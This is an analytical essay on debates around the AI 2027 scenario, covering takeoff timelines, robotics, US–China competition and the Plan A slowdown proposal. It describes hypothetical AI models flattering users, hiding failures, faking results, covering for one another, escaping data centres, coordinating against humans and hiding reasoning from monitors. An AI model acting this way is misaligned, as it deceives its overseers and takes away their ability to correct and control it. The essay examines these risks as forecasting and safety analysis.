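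Patel also doubted that a company could quickly learn to run an organisation of countless AI copies, because people needed much trial and error to arrive at the joint-stock company. Kokotajlo answered that the AIs would have as much time to solve such problems in a week as people have in a year. Mowshowitz expected the delay to be negligible. He argued that organisations are hard to run because their members have different aims and can't fully trust one another, and that copies with the same goal would have neither problem. At worst, he thought, the copies could imitate human institutions.

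This is an effective reply to Patel, who had granted that the copies would share a goal. The LessWrong commenter, however, expected copies to massage their statistics to get good results, and other copies to notice and cover for them. The reply doesn't address that objection, because such agents could cooperate well and still produce bad research.

### Weapons, electricity and robots

A superintelligence would still have to get new physical weapons built. One critic, quoted by a reader under the roundup, found it hard to imagine what military breakthroughs intelligence alone could achieve, since a new missile or drone needs prototypes, tests and factories. The reader replied that software takes up much of the time in developing a modern weapon, and that a better designer would catch many faults before the first prototype. Cyberattacks need no factory, and in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways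 From AI 2027*, Alexander expected hacking to be among the first AI skills to matter geopolitically, partly because AI was improving so quickly at coding. These are good replies for cyberattacks and design work, but an army would still need time to manufacture a new missile in quantity.

Other readers argued about electricity. One complained that the scenario has AI companies buying up existing and planned power capacity but doesn't model the permits and queues involved. Another answered that an industry with so much money could easily outbid everyone else, or pay a steel mill to shut down. The first reader pointed out that closing a steel mill doesn't build transformers or move cooling equipment to a data centre. Companies could avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, but they would still need permits and turbines, and he thought they could not add more than 100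 gigawatts that way by 2027.

The power shortage is a problem mostly for the later part of the scenario. The 2027 takeoff comes mainly from better algorithms, which can run on chips that companies already have. The industrial boom of 2028, when factories produce millions of robots, needs new power, materials and machinery all at once.

Alexander and Patel debated whether robot makers could reach a million units a month within a year. Alexander said companies could buy and convert existing factories. This took about three years in the Second World War, and he expected a superintelligence to do better, particularly if an arms race pushed governments to waive the usual rules. Patel estimated that robots would need ten years to sustain their own economy. Kokotajlo took this to mean that they broadly agreed, but that understates the gap, since in the race ending the AIs can do without people by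 2030. Mowshowitz found it "so bizarre" not to be very bullish on robots once superintelligence exists, even if they took longer than in the scenario.

This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about where inventions come from. Patel thought that many came from people tinkering, and that humans owe their success more to accumulated culture than to raw intelligence. Alexander replied that a team of botanists dropped into an unfamiliar land would work out which plants were safe much faster than its first inhabitants did. Mowshowitz thought even this conceded too much. He argued that people relied on culture because they weren't clever or long-lived enough to do without it, and that a superintelligence would also be better at tinkering. That may be true, but even a better tinkerer would have to wait for physical processes, such as steel cooling. Mowshowitz and AI 2027 make a strong case that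 physical progress would speed up, but a much weaker one that it would take any particular number of months.

### The forecasts in late 2026

METR's time horizons had prompted much of the original argument, and another METR estimate reopened it in autumn 2026. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That put the speed-up five months ahead of AI 2027, although events overall had been running behind the scenario's predictions.

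The forecasters had not expected such a large speed-up by November. Less than three months earlier, its probability was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs. At the time, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. In November, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

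Several methods supported the same conclusion. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The median was February 2027 in runs of the forecasters' main model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, and later in runs that also matched a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The METR estimate influenced the forecasters most, but it was very uncertain. If Anthropic's progress was only 1.3 times its old rate, AI contributed a speed-up of about 1.2, and there would have been much less reason to change the forecast.

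The estimate also describes a company whose researchers use AI, so it doesn't show that AI can come up with the key ideas by itself. AI may well be speeding up research considerably while people still supply much of the taste, and the LessWrong commenter expected progress to get difficult at that stage.

Mowshowitz responded to the new forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* (18 November 2026), putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction, but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, because of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their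 own progress. Patel, who had argued in 2025 that there would be bottlenecks, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

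## Alignment, China and the role of governments

Late in 2027, OpenBrain has worrying but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4, its best AI, is misaligned. It can patch the AI until the warning signs disappear and keep racing. The scenario reaches its slowdown ending only if OpenBrain instead goes back to an earlier model and rebuilds with AIs that reason in English, so that people can read their reasoning.

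Kokotajlo and colleagues trace the misalignment to how OpenBrain trains its models. The company can't set an AI's goals directly, so it rewards results that look good. Agent-3, the model before Agent-4, flatters users, hides its failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull experiments look exciting. After more training these incidents become rarer, but nobody can tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. One test is to have it judge the same plan twice, first as OpenBrain's work and then as a competitor's, to see whether its verdict changes. The safety team also tests its methods on models it has deliberately misaligned, and the methods fail on the worst of them.

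### Why the good ending needs luck

Mowshowitz thought this was a good example of how alignment could fail, but he had much less faith in the rescue. In the companion post he wrote that a single pause and rollback succeeds only because of "rather fortunate assumptions". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (July 2026), he compared the ending to "a hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. He thought the authors had let it succeed to show that survival was possible in theory.

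OpenBrain has to be lucky several times. The evidence has to turn up while people can still act on it, the committee has to act even though the evidence is inconclusive, and OpenBrain has to solve alignment within a few months without losing its lead over China. Wei Dai raised another weak point, asking why Agent-4 lets its developers lock the memory its copies share when it knows how they look for misalignment.

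In a reply published with colleagues, Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at corporate politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. He also said that trying to escape earlier would have been very risky. He added that the race ending depicts an AI that gets its way through persuasion, so readers could treat the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

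Harms, writing for MIRI, expected Agent-4 to have read AI 2027 and to escape its data centres as a precaution. He saw "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. He also worried that developers who try to make AI safer by keeping whichever agents seem safe, as they do in that ending, may end up with agents that are good at seeming safe.

People might also ignore a warning. Alexander pointed out to Patel that AIs already lie to people and occasionally threaten them, and nobody cares because everyone understands why it happens. Mowshowitz, who had been collecting such incidents in a series of posts, thought developers could easily shrug off or patch over the one that mattered. Harms expected every alarm to be ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore it. On this view, developers are more likely to choose the patch.

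### AIs that understand what people mean

Patel objected that some of the old fears had not come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had asked how people could specify what they wanted without an AI misunderstanding them, but language models turned out to have a good deal of common sense about what people mean.

Mowshowitz agreed that it was a pleasant surprise that current models follow the gist of a vague request, but was tired of people treating this as a decisive point. He argued that a slightly wrong interpretation rarely does much damage now because the models' abilities are limited. A more capable AI will pursue its interpretation much harder, so the same error will matter more. People will also want agents to do exactly what they ask, which gives developers a reason to train away some of the common sense. And the world will become strange enough that an ordinary reading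 of a request may no longer be a good guide. Mowshowitz guessed that Yudkowsky would call "follow the spirit of what I say" another imperfect instruction, which a powerful enough AI could carry out with fatal results.

Alexander's simpler answer was that an AI can understand exactly what its developers meant and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. Agent-3, for example, understands what honesty is. Patel's objection therefore counters the fear that an AI will misunderstand its instructions, but AI 2027 doesn't rely on that fear.

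Mowshowitz predicts that common sense will protect people less and less, but he doesn't say how quickly. He later thought the decline might have begun. In an interview after GPT-5's release in 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he said that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, seemed to make models less aligned in fundamental ways.

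### Whether AIs would unite against people

Patel also noted that people behave badly too, and that societies cope by spreading power around. He asked why AIs would be different from the many human groups that were predicted to unite against everyone else and mostly didn't.

Alexander replied that groups of people do plot against other groups. He thought AIs were more likely to do so because they would be much more powerful than people, clearly distinct from them and very similar to one another. Mowshowitz relied mainly on the similarity. AIs that know they all reason the same way can expect one another to reach the same decision, so they can coordinate without thinking of themselves as a group.

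Kokotajlo argued that people would lose even if the AIs didn't unite. His example was the European powers, which fought one another throughout the age of conquest and still took over much of the world. Mowshowitz agreed that divided AIs would end up in control, and compared humanity to the ground under fighting elephants.

This argument is convincing once AIs hold most of the power. Before that, their divisions could be very useful to people. OpenBrain has older models monitor newer ones and plays copies of Agent-3 off against each other, and both methods work only if the AIs don't cover for one another. Whether people get the warning in time may therefore depend on whether AIs coordinate, even if coordination makes little difference afterwards.

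### Neuralese and the cost of readable reasoning

Most current models work through a hard problem by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Agent-3 instead uses neuralese, passing long lists of numbers back into itself without turning them into words. In a comment on Mowshowitz's roundup, a reader quoted a critic who called neuralese "totally fictional", and pointed out that it was more or less the "chain of continuous thought" that Hao and colleagues at Meta had described in 2024. The critic was wrong that Kokotajlo and colleagues had made it up, although they said that, as far as they knew, no leading company had yet used it in its best models.

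Neuralese is attractive because it can carry much more information than text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) conveys log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, per token, which is roughly the size of a single number inside the model. Neuralese passes back an internal vector of several thousand numbers, so it may carry over 1,000 times as much.

The drawback of neuralese is slower training. When a model learns from existing text, it can practise predicting every word of a sentence at once because the earlier words are already known. With neuralese, it has to produce the vector for one word before it can start on the next. *AI 2027* predicted that better techniques would make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027, partly because companies would do more of their training after the initial stage of learning from existing text. Harms was unsure that the necessary breakthrough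 would come. A LessWrong post, *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, collects six arguments for the shift and seven against, one of which is that readable reasoning has business value.

Mowshowitz's "key question", about how much computing power plain text requires, matters because the answer determines how much safety would slow OpenBrain down. If OpenBrain is three months ahead of DeepCent and only OpenBrain insists on plain text, DeepCent would need 30 months to catch up if OpenBrain's progress were 10% slower, and six months if it were 50% slower. In a takeoff of less than a year, OpenBrain could stay ahead with the smaller slowdown but probably not with the larger one, especially after losing part of its lead to the rebuild.

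Alexander hoped that real researchers considering neuralese would remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in AI 2027. But written reasoning can become less useful even if nobody adopts neuralese. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. AI 2027 suggests a similar possibility, that companies might train chains of thought to look nice and so teach AIs to communicate secretly in harmless-looking messages.

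### The chance of doom

Kokotajlo and Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 but gave very different estimates of the chance of doom, meaning that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Kokotajlo put it at about 70% and Alexander at about 20%.

The gap comes partly from Alexander's view that something like alignment might happen by default. Mowshowitz was fairly close to certain that it wouldn't, and said Alexander was "basically on the hopium". But he agreed with Alexander that AIs would want to solve alignment so they could align their successors to themselves. This is reassuring only if those AIs are already on humanity's side. In the race ending, Agent-4 solves alignment for its own benefit.

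### China, open models and rival companies

Many critics thought AI 2027 made China too weak. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained said it underestimated the chance of China matching or overtaking the United States. Harms also disliked the idea that China suddenly "wakes up" in 2026. He expected its leaders to be content to follow closely, stealing algorithms but not risking their spies to steal model weights. He thought China could catch up or take the lead by August 2027 if it then brought its researchers together while American companies stayed separate.

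In reply, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power in 2025, OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's total into one national project, while the leading American company has perhaps 15–20%.

That makes the American lead in any single project only 1.5 to 2 times. The authors also estimated that the computing power used for the largest AI grows about fourfold a year, so that lead is worth about three and a half to six months. Their figures support a narrow American lead, which a long pause would use up.

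By 2026 the gap between the models themselves looked narrower too. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two or three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. The essay adds that four of the six most-used models on one leaderboard in April 2026 were Chinese, though their low prices help explain that.

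Sources disagree about how China caught up. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation fits Harms's picture of a close follower better than it fits AI 2027's scenario, in which China steals the weights. But distilling a model requires access to its outputs, which favours AI 2027. If American companies kept their best models to themselves, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, the gap could widen again.

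The size of the gap also matters for open models, which anyone can download and run. Some people hope open models will prevent any one company from becoming too powerful. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that the best open models were a year or two behind and that takeoff would last only about that long. In his view, when the leading AIs passed human level, open models would be only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025. He also expected governments to discourage open releases once AI became good at hacking.

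His argument is weaker if the lag is three months. On the scenario's timeline, a rival three months behind would already have a superhuman AI researcher when the leader reached superintelligence in December 2027. But the lag would stay at three months only if developers kept releasing their best models during takeoff, and both Alexander and the scenario predict that they won't.

Harms also thought it was a serious mistake for the scenario to have a single American front-runner. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together, and he expected them to stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. He also doubted that companies would keep their best models secret, since they need releases to attract staff and investors.

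The authors replied that most industries have a leader and that a fast takeoff turns a small lead into a large one. If research on algorithms goes 25 times as fast, a one-month lead equals about two years of ordinary progress. This assumes that the leader's discoveries don't leak, which was Harms's main point. And if three American companies are nearly level, a committee at one of them can't slow AI down by itself, because a rollback would give the lead to one of the others.

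### The rest of the world

In AI 2027, people in the United States or China make almost every important decision. A reader of Mowshowitz's roundup linked to an essay protesting that people elsewhere weren't all "NPCs", the background characters of a video game. Another reader asked what they might do and, to show how unlikely a third contender was, suggested that France could scrap much of its regulation, offer AI researchers lifetime visas and set aside 10 gigawatts of power.

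Harms argued more convincingly that other countries matter. He thought that India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might take in an escaped Agent-4 and recognise it as a person in return for its help, and that if both superpowers paused, some developers would take their models abroad. A country could ruin a slowdown in either of these ways without having a leading AI company. Another reader found even the good ending bleak, because "alignment" there seemed to mean serving American interests and left out the reader's own children.

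### Whether governments wake up, and who should be in charge

Patel pointed out that no political leader seemed to take even AGI seriously in 2025, yet in AI 2027 the US and Chinese governments both come to understand what is happening. Kokotajlo was unsure about this too. He expected the change to be gradual, and thought companies would brief the president deliberately, to win his support. Harms doubted that AI would become the Trump administration's second priority by February 2027, as the scenario has it. The AI 2027 team replied that the administration's April 2025 decision to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China was a sign that it sometimes took good advice on AI.

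Governments have since become more involved than the sceptics expected. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and Mowshowitz wrote in July that the US government's response would have sounded "rather fantastical" a few months earlier. This doesn't settle a narrower worry of Harms's, that leaders would treat a misaligned AI like an unruly employee who needs closer supervision, when the problem might be that developers had built the wrong kind of mind.

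Patel wondered whether calls for the government to take over AI companies would backfire by making safety a lower priority. Mowshowitz was more hopeful than most about security officials. He expected them to be "very safety-pilled when the time comes", because they already understood that new technologies can be dangerous and, in his experience, quickly became curious about the right questions. But he thought politicians might wreck the security agencies first, and he didn't expect the current executive leadership to be level-headed.

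He didn't want nationalisation in 2025. He thought the heads of AI companies were clearly better than the politicians but not obviously better than career security officials, so a lot depended on who in the government would be in charge. Kokotajlo had changed his mind about nationalisation several times and trusted neither side. He wanted companies to publish more about their safety work so that outside researchers could help. Mowshowitz also favoured rules on transparency and liability, and more expertise within government.

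### A plan for slowing down

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the positive vision it had promised its critics. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but does not predict that they will. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this delay a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

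Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Very few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the two governments can control where new ones go. They trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' electricity use, and expect to find about 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is doing.

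Both countries raise the permitted level of AI together and stop in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant people. They spend the next several years using those AIs to work on alignment. Without a race, nobody has to switch to neuralese to keep up, so people can go on reading the AIs' reasoning. AIs from other companies and countries also watch for trouble.

The authors don't want to wait much longer than that because arms-control deals tend to collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. They also calculate that a cheating government could secretly build a dangerous AI with the missing 1.5% of chips, but that this would take more than a decade.

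AI 2040 largely fixes what Mowshowitz disliked about the slowdown ending by giving researchers years rather than months to solve alignment, but it relies on political luck instead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections wouldn't help, because the two sides would disagree about who ends up ahead.

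Mowshowitz took this seriously and thought that if China insisted on equality from the start, there was probably no deal both sides could accept, although a crisis could change that. He noted that peace treaties often look impossible until somebody signs them, and that both countries would have much to gain. He didn't endorse Plan A, but he wanted people to work on it and asked its critics to propose something better.

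He also agreed with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that the disagreement comes mainly from different expectations about AI. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology see strict controls on chips as a threat to freedom with little benefit, while those who expect superintelligence by 2030 think the controls are worth considering despite that threat. Nate Soares of MIRI accepts the danger but doubts that Plan A would address it, because he expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He values the plan mostly because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down development entirely.

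After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Plan A would require both governments to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.
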